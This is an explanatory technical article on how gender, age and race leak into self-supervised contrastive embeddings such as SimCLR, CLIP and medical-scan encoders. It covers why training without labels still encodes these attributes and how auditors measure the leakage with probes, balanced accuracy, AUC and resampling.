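# Sensitive attributes in self-supervised contrastive representations: how they leak in and how to remove them

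## Contrastive pretraining and what counts as leakage

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, turns each example (a photograph, a recording, a row of a table) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of two altered copies of the same example closer together and the embeddings of different examples further apart. Companies, hospitals and researchers then use the embeddings as inputs for other tasks. Embeddings of faces, voices and medical scans often reveal the person's gender, age or race, even though the encoder was not trained to identify these attributes.

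### One photograph through SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple contrastive method for images. Suppose its training data include a portrait of a woman with long dark hair. The program draws a batch of N photographs that includes the portrait and makes two randomly altered copies of each. For each copy, it cuts out a patch and enlarges it, sometimes mirrors it, shifts the colours and blurs it. One copy of the portrait may show half a face in greenish light, while the other shows mostly hair and is nearly grey.

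These two copies are called views of the portrait. The view the calculation starts from is the anchor, and the other is its positive. The batch holds 2N views, and the 2(N − 1) views of other photographs are the anchor's negatives. The default batch size of 4,096 gives 8,190 negatives. Nobody inspects them, so some may well show other women with long dark hair.

Each view passes through two networks. The encoder f, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard image network), produces the embedding h, 2,048 numbers long. The projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, compresses h into a vector z of 128 numbers. The loss compares the z vectors by cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For an anchor i with positive j, the loss is

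$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The index k runs over every view in the batch except the anchor, so the denominator contains the positive and all the negatives. The engineer sets the temperature τ, a positive number. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the positive when picking out, from the 2N − 1 candidates, the view from the same photograph as the anchor. Training averages the loss over all anchors and adjusts f and g together to lower it.

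A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the anchor. In a batch with N = 2, the anchor has one positive and two negatives; suppose their similarities to the anchor are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. At τ = 0.1 the positive gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At τ = 1 the probability falls to 0.42 and the loss rises to 0.86. The more similar negative accounts for 98% of the negatives' part of the denominator at τ = 0.1, but only 60% at τ = 1. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a simple classifier reached 64.4% accuracy on embeddings trained at τ = 0.1 and 58.0% on those trained at τ = 1.

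Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) had earlier called this loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They used it on speech, where the positive was a later moment of the same recording. Chen and colleagues call their version NT-Xent, but Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, write InfoNCE with cosine similarity and a temperature, which leaves only minor differences between the two.

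After training, Chen and colleagues throw away the projection head and keep the encoder. They found that the encoder's output, h, was a better representation than the head's output, z, by more than ten percentage points, and suspected that the head discards information. To check, they trained small networks to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using h and 25.6% using z, where guessing would give 25%. Because h can hold information that z has lost, removing gender from z during training doesn't guarantee that it is gone from h, which is the vector people reuse.

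### Captions, class labels and losses without negatives

SimCLR is purely self-supervised because the positive is another view of the same example, chosen without human judgement. Other methods use the same loss but get their positives from different sources.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, an image encoder and a text encoder learn together to give high similarity to the N real pairs and low similarity to the other N² − N possible pairings. Whether this counts as self-supervision is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers that learned from images paired with text and described the approach as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively.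 For sensitive attributes, the practical difference is that people wrote the captions, which can state a person's gender through words such as "businesswoman".

Supervised contrastive learning goes further and uses class labels. In the loss of Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, every view in the batch that shares the anchor's class is a positive:

$$\ell_i=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in P(i)}\left[-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}\right]$$

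P(i) is the set of those positives, and the anchor's loss is an average over them. The vectors z have length 1, so the dot product is again the cosine similarity. With a single positive, the formula reduces to SimCLR's. The loss pulls together the representations of two photographs of different dogs, whereas SimCLR pushes them apart.

Two widely used families of self-supervised image encoder are trained without a contrastive loss. The first includes the encoder that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) describe in *DINOv2*. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark of 24 frozen encoders, classifies it as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on other crops of the same image. The second family is masked autoencoders. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide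 about 75% of an image's patches and train the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Neither family uses negatives, so removal methods that work by choosing the negatives can't be applied to these encoders, but tests and corrections that need only the finished embeddings can.

### Many tasks on one encoder

The usual way to reuse an encoder is to freeze it (keep its weights fixed) and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. The classifier is often linear, meaning it computes one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their frozen encoder's embeddings for twelve datasets, including images of food, cars, aircraft, pets and flowers. Oquab and colleagues explicitly aimed for features that work across tasks without further training of the encoder.

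Training the encoder once and reusing it saves a lot of computation, but every small classifier built on it receives whatever information the embedding contains. That may include gender, whether or not the classifier's builders know. Whether using gender improves a classifier's accuracy depends on the labels for its task. A flower classifier gains nothing from the photographer's gender, but a classifier trained on a firm's past hiring decisions gains accuracy by using the applicant's gender if those decisions favoured men.

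### Leakage, reliance and disparity

A sensitive attribute, written A, is a personal characteristic such as gender, age, race or accent. A proxy feature is another feature that correlates with A, as hair length does with gender. Deleting A from the data achieves little because its proxies remain. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, left age and income out of the input to a self-organising map, an unsupervised method with no contrastive loss. Both still appeared as dominant axes of the embedding.

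Leakage is how well someone can predict A from the embedding. The standard test is a probe, a classifier trained on the frozen embeddings to predict A. In 2018, van den Oord and colleagues effectively ran one to demonstrate the quality of speech features they had pretrained without speaker labels. A linear classifier on those features picked the right speaker out of 251 in 97.4% of cases, compared with 98.5% for a network trained from the start with speaker labels. Although speaker identity is a different attribute from gender or accent, someone who knows who is speaking usually knows both.

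Reliance is how much a downstream prediction uses the sensitive attribute A. Group disparity is a difference between groups in either the rate of positive decisions (the demographic parity gap) or the true-positive and false-positive rates (the equalised odds gap).

Evidence of one of these isn't necessarily evidence of another, though people often treat it that way. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on frozen embeddings of chest X-rays to flag pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Here A is the patient's sex, and disparity means a gap in error rates.

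An embedding can leak sex even when a classifier built on it neither relies on sex nor performs worse for one group. For example, a probe may be able to predict sex from the embedding, while a pneumothorax classifier uses only signs at the edge of the lung that look alike in men and women. The classifier detects 90% of cases in both groups, with the same low false-positive rate.

A classifier can rely on sex even when the embedding contains no trace of it and error rates are equal for men and women. For example, a hospital could add the sex entry from the patient's record as a second input, and the classifier could apply one rule to men and another to women. The staff could then tune the two rules until the error rates match.

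Disparity without leakage is the least intuitive case. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a collapsed lung. The embedding carries no information about sex and the classifier gets no other input, so it flags both sexes at the same rate, say 200 of each. All 200 flags among the men could be correct, but at least 100 of those among the women must be false alarms, which is 11% of the 900 healthy women. Tuning the classifier does not help, because when illness rates differ and flag rates do not, both error rates can match across the sexes only if the classifier is no better than guessing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for embeddings in general, which is related to a known conflict between fairness criteria.

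Disparity, leakage and reliance are usually mixed together in real studies. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports performance differences between patient groups, particularly by age, and treats them as a hint that the embeddings encode the attributes. Those differences alone would be weak evidence, but probes also recovered sex and age at better than chance from every model tested. Race was harder to recover. Nearest-neighbour classifiers stayed near chance on almost all the models, though a small neural network still recovered it. The study therefore establishes disparity and leakage, but showing reliance would require a further experiment, such as altering the age information in the embedding and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

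### Who is harmed

One kind of harm falls on the people a system makes decisions about. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, warn that ordinary self-supervised training will pick up gender and ethnicity unless someone intervenes, and that this may lead to unfair decisions in tasks where neither should count. For example, a linear classifier on CLIP's features correctly identifies gender for 96.5% of the faces that the FairFace dataset labels White and 97.7% of the others. Radford and colleagues also had CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace images using labels that included "thief", "criminal" and the names of several apes. CLIP put 16.5% of male images and 9.8% of female images into the crime-related classes. It put about 14% of the images of Black people into the non-human classes, compared with less than 8% for every other group.

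Some of that comes from the choice of class labels rather than the encoder. When Radford and colleagues added the label "child", the share of three- to nine-year-olds assigned to a crime-related or non-human class fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, even though the embeddings were the same. Radford and colleagues also caution that smaller accuracy gaps between groups do not guarantee fairer effects, since a company can cite good accuracy on a minority group to justify deploying face recognition against that group.

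The other kind of harm occurs when someone infers a private fact from an embedding, even if no decision follows. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of images, which saves storage and computing and appears more private. He et al. (2026) distinguish the custodian who releases the embeddings, the honest recipient who trains a classifier for the agreed task, and an attacker who wants to learn something else. In their example, the agreed task is again detecting pneumothorax, and the private fact is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes, trains a probe on their embeddings, and applies it to other patients' embeddings.

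Part of what this attacker learns comes from the diagnosis, not the embedding. In the 19,237 X-rays that He and colleagues use, a tube appears in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and in about 1% of those without, so anyone who has the diagnosis can infer a good deal about whether a tube is present, however the embedding is changed. He and colleagues call this imputation and use "conditional leakage" for what the embedding adds among patients with the same diagnosis; a probe alone does not separate the two.

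How much an attacker can learn varies a good deal between encoders. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders on two collections of brain scans. They assumed the attacker had the released embeddings, the public encoder and some other scans. The best attack on sex used a contrastive encoder and reached 95.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two sexes, so guessing scores 50%). Non-contrastive encoders also leaked sex on the same scans, with attacks reaching 87.2% on a self-distilled encoder trained on everyday photographs and 88.5% on one trained with labels to outline organs. The five encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so the figures cannot be used to rank the training objectives.

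Bajar and colleagues also tried to match scans of the same patient taken at different times. On the larger collection, OASIS-2, they correctly matched 58% of scans using the encoder whose embeddings best predicted sex. They matched 92% using another encoder, trained using anatomical measurements and age, even though its embeddings were the worst of the five for predicting sex. A hospital that tests its embeddings only for sex could release the second encoder in the belief that it is the safest.

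## Why training without labels still encodes gender, age and race

Any feature that helps the encoder pick the positive out of the candidates lowers the contrastive loss. Both views of a portrait show the same person and therefore the same gender, while roughly half of the negatives in a balanced batch show people of the other gender. An encoder whose embedding separates men from women can rule out that half. This separation therefore lowers the loss even without gender labels, and the same goes for age, race and accent.

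### The best possible score

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the scores that make the InfoNCE loss as low as possible. Let x be the anchor and y₁, …, y_N the candidates. One candidate, the positive, comes from p(y|x), the distribution of views that share a source with x. The others come from p(y), the distribution of views in the whole dataset. Each candidate is equally likely beforehand to be the positive, so Bayes' rule gives

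$$P(y_i \text{ is the positive}) = \frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

The model's own probability has the same form, with exp s(x, y) in place of each ratio, where s is the similarity divided by the temperature. The loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, which happens when

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} + C(x)$$

C(x) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Van den Oord and colleagues describe it as a constant, but Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues point out in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) that it can differ between anchors.

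The ratio divides how often a given kind of candidate is the anchor's partner by how often that kind appears in the data. Suppose an encoder can detect only gender, and half of the people in the data are women. A female anchor's partner is always female, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for female candidates and 0 for male ones. For a female anchor, the encoder therefore does best by giving all women the same high score and all men the lowest possible score.

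Averaged over true pairs, the log ratio is the mutual information I(x; y), the amount that one view reveals about the other. Van den Oord and colleagues show that I(x; y) ≥ log N − L, where L is the loss, so training raises a lower bound on the information the views share. If each view reveals the attribute A without error, that information splits into two parts:

$$I(x;y) = H(A) + I(x;y\mid A)$$

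H(A), the entropy of the attribute, measures how unpredictable it is across the dataset. The second term is the information the views share among people with the same value of A. An attribute contributes nothing if it never varies, because its entropy is then zero, or if the two views don't share it.

Ryu and colleagues prove that log N − L cannot measure mutual information with any finite number of candidates, although people often treat it as if it did. If the views share 2 bits, the figure cannot exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. They also designed a corrected loss that recovers the ratio without the stray factor C(x), but it did not produce better encoders. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, a linear classifier reached 65.7% accuracy on embeddings trained with the corrected loss and 66.0% on those trained with plain InfoNCE. These results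 don't weaken the argument about leakage, because it depends on which features lower the loss, not on how accurately the loss measures information.

### What gender is worth in a batch of 256

With 256 candidates, half of them of the anchor's gender, an untrained encoder that scores all candidates equally gives the positive a probability of 1/256, so the loss is ln 256 = 5.55 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An encoder that encodes only gender spreads the probability over the 128 candidates of the anchor's gender, and the loss falls to ln 128 = 4.85 nats. The reduction is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the entropy of an even two-way split.

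Cosine similarity cannot fall below −1, which limits how far a real encoder can lower the scores of candidates of the other gender. At a temperature of 0.1 this limit hardly matters, because a candidate at −1 gets e⁻²⁰ times the weight of a candidate at 1. At a temperature of 1 it gets 14% of the weight, and the gain from encoding gender shrinks to 0.57 nats.

The whole task requires 5.55 nats of information, so gender provides an eighth of it. An attribute with more groups can provide more. Seven equally common accents would provide ln 7 = 1.95 nats, over a third of the total.

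Suppose 80% of the people belong to one group and 20% to another. An anchor from the minority shares its group with about 51 of the 256 candidates, so knowing the group lowers its loss by ln 5 = 1.61 nats. An anchor from the majority shares its group with about 205 candidates, so the reduction is only ln 1.25 = 0.22 nats. The average reduction, weighted by group size, is 0.50 nats. With a 95/5 split, the average drops to 0.20 nats, but the reduction for a minority anchor rises to 3.00 nats.

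Imbalance therefore lowers the average gain from encoding the attribute and concentrates it in the smaller group. In the 80/20 case, the minority fifth of the anchors provides 64% of the gain. Once the encoder has separated the groups, it has about 51 candidates left to tell apart for a minority anchor and about 205 for a majority anchor, so it gets less training in distinguishing minority members from one another. That could leave their embeddings less detailed and make later classifiers less accurate for them, although we can't conclude this from the arithmetic alone.

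An engineer can remove the gain by drawing all the negatives from the anchor's own group, since knowing the group then rules nobody out.

### Augmentation decides what the views share

Augmentations such as random cropping, mirroring, colour shifts and blur are meant to stop the encoder from matching views by superficial details. The encoder can still use whatever they leave unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a formal version of this. It models a picture as the output of a rendering function f applied to hidden variables, which it divides into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. The two views are f(c, s) and f(c, s̃), where s̃ is the altered style.

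The version of the theorem closest to SimCLR makes these assumptions:

- The rendering function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so two different settings of the hidden variables never give the same picture.
- The hidden variables are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and the new value can fall anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the old one.
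- The encoder g is smooth, produces exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and reaches the global minimum of the loss below.

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term pulls the embeddings of the two views together. The second favors high entropy, which spreads the embeddings out. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of negatives grows. Under these assumptions, the embedding is an invertible function of the content c, so it preserves all the content and depends on nothing else. The hidden variables may be correlated, and content may influence style.

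Cropping, colour shifts and blur don't change a person's gender or age. Both therefore count as content, and according to the theorem the best encoder has to keep them. Race is a little less clearly content because colour shifts alter skin tone, though they don't change the shape of the face. Gender also stops being clearly content when a crop misses the face, since it may then be visible in only one of the views.

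The same reasoning applies to voices. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) notes that nothing in contrastive training forces embeddings to be invariant to gender, age or accent. It argues that learning to tell utterances apart reinforces whatever demographic patterns the recordings contain.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation using Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained encoders with InfoNCE under different augmentations, then tried to recover each factor from the embedding. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and randomly guessing the object class would score about 0.14.

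| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

When trained with small crops alone, the encoder matched views by background colour and learned nothing about the object. Colour distortion made the background useless for matching, and an encoder trained with both recognised every object.

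The table also shows a gap between the theorem and practice. Neither augmentation changes an object's class, so class was content in all three rows, but only the combination preserved it fully. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several reasons: the theorem describes the global optimum with unlimited data, it treats discrete variables such as class as if they were continuous, and edits to an image tend to change several hidden variables at once. Gender, as datasets record it, is also discrete. The theorem explains why gender is available to the encoder and why keeping it helps in training, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular encoder keeps it.

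Making an attribute part of style, by using augmentations that change it, doesn't reliably remove it from the embedding. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the embedding explained 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent, but 80% when style depended partly on content, because content then predicted style. An augmentation that changed the apparent age of a face would have the same problem if clothing or hairstyle still correlated with age. Style can also be encoded when the embedding has spare dimensions. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder more dimensions than there were content variables, it stored style in the extra ones, since that raises the embedding's entropy.

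### Features compete

Identifying the positive in a batch of 256 takes at most ln 256 ≈ 5.55 nats of information. Once the encoder can do this with near certainty, additional features barely reduce the loss, and the encoder may never learn them. Researchers call this feature suppression.

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10, another set of small images, by adding a different watermark to the top-left corner of each photograph and keeping it in both views. SimCLR's loss soon fell to zero, which left little training signal for learning about dogs or horses. Without the watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

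In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured how few added bits can make a contrastive encoder ignore a photograph altogether. They added channels to the usual red, green and blue ones and filled them with a random binary number, one bit per channel, repeated at every pixel. The number differed between images, but augmentation didn't change it. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size didn't prevent this. Lowering the temperature helped only slightly, and it made the encoder worse when there were no added bits.

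In the example with 256 candidates, so few bits are enough because each independent, evenly split bit halves the number of candidates that match the anchor. With 15 such bits, a given negative matches once in 32,768 times, so the bits nearly always identify the positive. Larger batches don't help much, because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the task difficult. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would require more than a billion examples per batch.

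The bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder. This generative model learns by reconstructing its input, so it still has to encode the photograph after it has stored the random number. In preliminary tests, however, the bits also suppressed other features in BYOL, a self-supervised method that uses no negatives.

Suppression occurs between ordinary visible features as well as with artificial random bits. Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 pixels across and enlarged the second from 20 to 80. At a temperature of 0.2, a linear classifier's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, little better than the 16.5% it reached on an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit was 99.4%. A network trained with labels still scored 99.0% on the small digit.

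Gender carries at most one bit of information when the data have two groups, so encoding it alone can't reduce the contrastive loss as far as possible, and richer features might make it redundant. But a person's identity carries many bits, almost eight for the 251 speakers in van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments if they are equally common. An encoder that learns to recognise voices in order to match recordings also encodes gender.

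One comparison suggests that voices act as a shortcut. A linear classifier identified phones (individual speech sounds) from the embeddings with 57.3% accuracy when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the anchor's own speaker. With mixed speakers, the encoder could rule out many negatives by voice alone, and it learned less about what people were saying.

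Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even a perfectly minimised loss does not determine which features survive. They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its embeddings is the same whatever the feature's value, and as distinguishing it if different values land in separate regions. They prove that, with unlimited negatives, an encoder that suppresses a given feature and one that distinguishes it can both reach the minimum loss.

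The apparent contradiction with the content theorem, in which the encoder keeps all the content, comes mostly from a difference in embedding capacity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the embedding as many dimensions as there are content variables. In Robinson and colleagues' proof, each independent feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding, so any one feature can fill the available space, and the loss is the same whichever one does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulations, where the encoder kept only a mixture of part of the content when the embedding was too small.

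Training settings can also affect which features an encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values. Encoders with a lower loss were better at predicting colour and worse at predicting shape and texture. The encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly at high temperatures, and the reverse at low temperatures. Colour is the easy feature here, since a linear classifier can predict it fairly well even from an untrained network. Two encoders trained on the same faces at different temperatures could therefore leak gender to different degrees, and comparing their losses wouldn't show which leaked more.

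Robinson and colleagues also prove that if the anchor, positive and negatives all have the same value for a feature, minimising the loss suppresses that feature, again assuming independent features and in the limit of infinitely many negatives. This formalises the point about negatives from the anchor's own group. The result is less reassuring for real faces and voices, where gender is correlated with other features.

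More recent work continues to treat suppression mainly as a fault to repair. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), which studies audio embeddings, restates the mechanism: training favours whichever feature lowers the loss most cheaply and need not develop the alternatives. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, propose a different loss to preserve more features, and apply it to diagnosing leukaemia from images of blood cells. It rewards a large value of

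$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B\right)$$

Σ_W measures how much the embeddings of two views of the same example differ, and Σ_B measures how much the embeddings of different examples differ. Preserving more features is an improvement for a blood test but may harm privacy, because this loss rewards directions that vary little between views and a lot between patients, such as one that encodes sex.

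Wu and colleagues say that an encoder suppresses a feature if no linear combination of the embedding's numbers reproduces it exactly. This definition matters for testing because a nonlinear function of the embedding may still determine the feature, so gender can be suppressed in this sense and remain fully recoverable.

### Proxies, and why deleting the column fails

An embedding can leak gender through a correlated feature, even if the encoder doesn't represent gender directly. Suppose that men and women are equally common and that hair length, short or long, correctly indicates gender for 90% of each. An encoder that has learned hair length gains only another 0.33 nats from learning gender, about half of the 0.69 it would gain without hair length. This reduces the training benefit of representing gender directly, but a probe that reads hair length from the embedding can still predict gender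 with 90% accuracy.

For this reason, withholding the attribute does little to keep it out of the representation. Photographs and recordings have no gender column to remove. In a table, an engineer can remove the column and, if careful, its most obvious proxies. Bingham and colleagues tested how much protection that gives. They used SOMtime, their self-organising map, which is not contrastive, so the results are evidence about the data and not about InfoNCE.

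SOMtime builds a large grid of prototypes, which are artificial rows of the table. For every real row, training moves the most similar prototype and its neighbours on the grid towards that row. A person's embedding consists of the grid position of their nearest prototype and the distance to it. Bingham and colleagues measured how well that distance ranked people by the withheld attribute, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly.

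The first dataset consisted of answers to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals. Among 4,018 Canadian respondents, no single answer had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35, but the distance's correlation with age reached 0.85. In the other four countries, it reached between 0.52 and 0.73.

The second test used US census records and is closer to what a cautious engineer would do. Bingham and colleagues removed age, every column whose correlation with age exceeded 0.3, and columns that had no clean numerical form. That left 25 of the original 40 columns, the strongest with a correlation of 0.27. The distance's correlation with age still reached 0.83. When they repeated the procedure for income and capital gains, the correlations reached 0.69 and 0.43.

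Filtering columns one at a time fails because weak proxies add up. If 16 columns are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.2 with age, their best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.8 (the square root of 16 × 0.2²). In the census data, principal component analysis, which preserves linear relationships, reached a correlation of just 0.36 with age, so most of what SOMtime recovered must lie in nonlinear combinations of columns. Across both datasets, the five standard methods Bingham and colleagues compared it with never exceeded 0.44. However, they searched those methods' embeddings only along straight lines, and a nonlinear probe might have found more.

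The contrastive objective rewards an encoder for keeping weak proxies for age. Any proxy that both views share helps the encoder identify the positive, however weakly it is related to age, and a probe can later combine these proxies to predict age. This doesn't mean that contrastive encoders leak more than others. Testing that would require audits that compare them directly.

Bingham and colleagues go further and claim that, in unsupervised pipelines, leakage of this kind is equivalent to unfairness. Their proof concerns two groups and a direction in the embedding whose correlation with group membership is r. Along that direction the group averages differ by

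$$\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation along the direction and p is one group's share of the population. With equal groups and r = 0.8, the averages lie 1.6 standard deviations apart. A score that follows this direction would treat the two groups very differently. But the proof establishes only that such a score exists, not that a classifier trained for a particular task relies on it.

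## How to measure leakage in a trained encoder

To measure leakage, an auditor needs the embeddings, each person's value of the attribute, and a record of which examples come from the same person. The auditor trains a probe to predict the attribute from some people's embeddings, then tests it on other people's. Small choices in this procedure can make the same encoder look safe or very leaky.

### Layer, split and probe

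The embeddings should come from the layer that people will reuse, normally the encoder's output. Testing the projection head's output usually understates leakage, because the head discards information that the encoder keeps. Fine-tuning the encoder changes its embeddings, so the auditor has to repeat the test afterward.

Next, the auditor divides the people, not the images, into a training set and a test set. Otherwise the probe can match a test image to training images of the same person and reuse the sex recorded for them. Bajar and colleagues tested a probe on MIRIAD, a collection of 523 brain scans of 69 people. It predicted sex from one encoder's embeddings with 69.5% balanced accuracy when nobody appeared in both sets. With the same encoder, the scan most similar to any given scan came from the same person 99.4% of the time. If each person's other scans were in the training set, a probe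 that copied the sex recorded for the most similar scan would be right at least 99.4% of the time.

The auditor then trains at least two probes, one linear and one nonlinear. A linear probe can miss an attribute that depends on how the embedding's numbers relate to each other. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and each number averages zero in both groups. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns nothing from this embedding because the groups have the same averages, but a neural network with one hidden layer can classify everyone correctly. The auditor should tune settings such as the learning rate and the number of hidden units on a third set of people, because tuning on the test set inflates the score.

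### What 80% accuracy is worth

Suppose the test set contains 800 men and 200 women. A probe that ignores the embedding and always answers "man" is right 80% of the time. Another probe, which does use the embedding, gives these answers:

| | Answer "man" | Answer "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 men | 720 | 80 |
| 200 women | 120 | 80 |

In a test set of 800 men and 200 women, a probe that classifies 720 of the men and 80 of the women correctly has an accuracy of (720 + 80)/1,000 = 80%. A probe that always answers "man" has the same accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group, is (90% + 40%)/2 = 65% for the first probe and (100% + 0%)/2 = 50% for the second. A probe that was right about 640 men and 160 women would also have 80% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 80%. An accuracy of 80% therefore can't be used to judge leakage without the group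 sizes and the errors in each group.

The problem is common in medical data. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports that embeddings of CT scans predicted sex and age very well and race less well. But 94% of the patients were White, so always answering "White" would have been 94% accurate, and a probe had few other patients to learn from. The study couldn't settle whether the embeddings encode race. Small differences between encoders are also hard to interpret without standard deviations, which *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) omits when it gives average accuracies for gender and ethnicity over five train-test splits.

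Balanced accuracy still depends on a threshold. A probe usually predicts "woman" when its score for "woman" exceeds 0.5, and a probe trained mostly on men may rarely give a score that high. The auditor can correct for this by giving each woman four times the weight of a man in training, or by reporting the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

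Suppose a probe gives two women scores of 0.45 and 0.30, and three men scores of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. The woman scores higher in five of the six woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would classify all five people as men, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. For an attribute with more than two groups, auditors usually compute an AUC for each group against the rest and average them, which can hide one group that is much easier to identify than the others.

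Sometimes the auditor wants a score for each person. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, divide the probe's probability for each group by that group's share of the training data. If q is the probability, π the share and c the person's true group, the score is

$$e = \frac{q_c/\pi_c}{\sum_k q_k/\pi_k}$$

If 80% of the people in the data are male and the probe gives a man a 0.8 probability of being male, his score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The probe's prediction for him adds no information beyond the share of men in the data.

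### Chance and margins of error

To find out what scores the audit produces when there is no leakage, the auditor shuffles the attribute labels among people, giving all of a person's examples the same label, and repeats the whole audit, including the tuning. A few hundred shuffles show how far scores vary from 50% by chance. If the shuffled scores centre well above 50%, the audit is flawed, usually because some people appear in both the training and test sets or because settings were tuned on the test set.

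Guessing doesn't always score 0.5, which is another reason to run the control. Askari and Golnari used a similar control for a different attack, which infers whether a patient's scans were in a classifier's training data. When they assigned patients to the training data at random, the top 1% of patients still scored about 0.61 or higher, where 0.5 would mean no information. This was partly because they took each patient's highest score over several images.

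An untrained encoder with the same architecture is also worth testing. Random weights still preserve much of an image's colour and brightness, so a probe may predict the attribute better than chance from the untrained encoder's embeddings. Comparing this probe's score with the score on the trained encoder shows how much easier training made it to predict the attribute.

The smaller group largely determines the margin of error. In the example with 200 women, the balanced accuracy of 65% has a 95% interval of about 61.5% to 68.5%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the women. Repeated examples from the same person add little information. Only 31 of the 69 people in MIRIAD are men, so misclassifying one more man in all his scans would lower a probe's balanced accuracy by roughly 1.6 percentage points, however many scans he had. The auditor should therefore compute intervals by resampling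 people, using the bootstrap. It draws a new test set from the people in the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score, perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of those scores.

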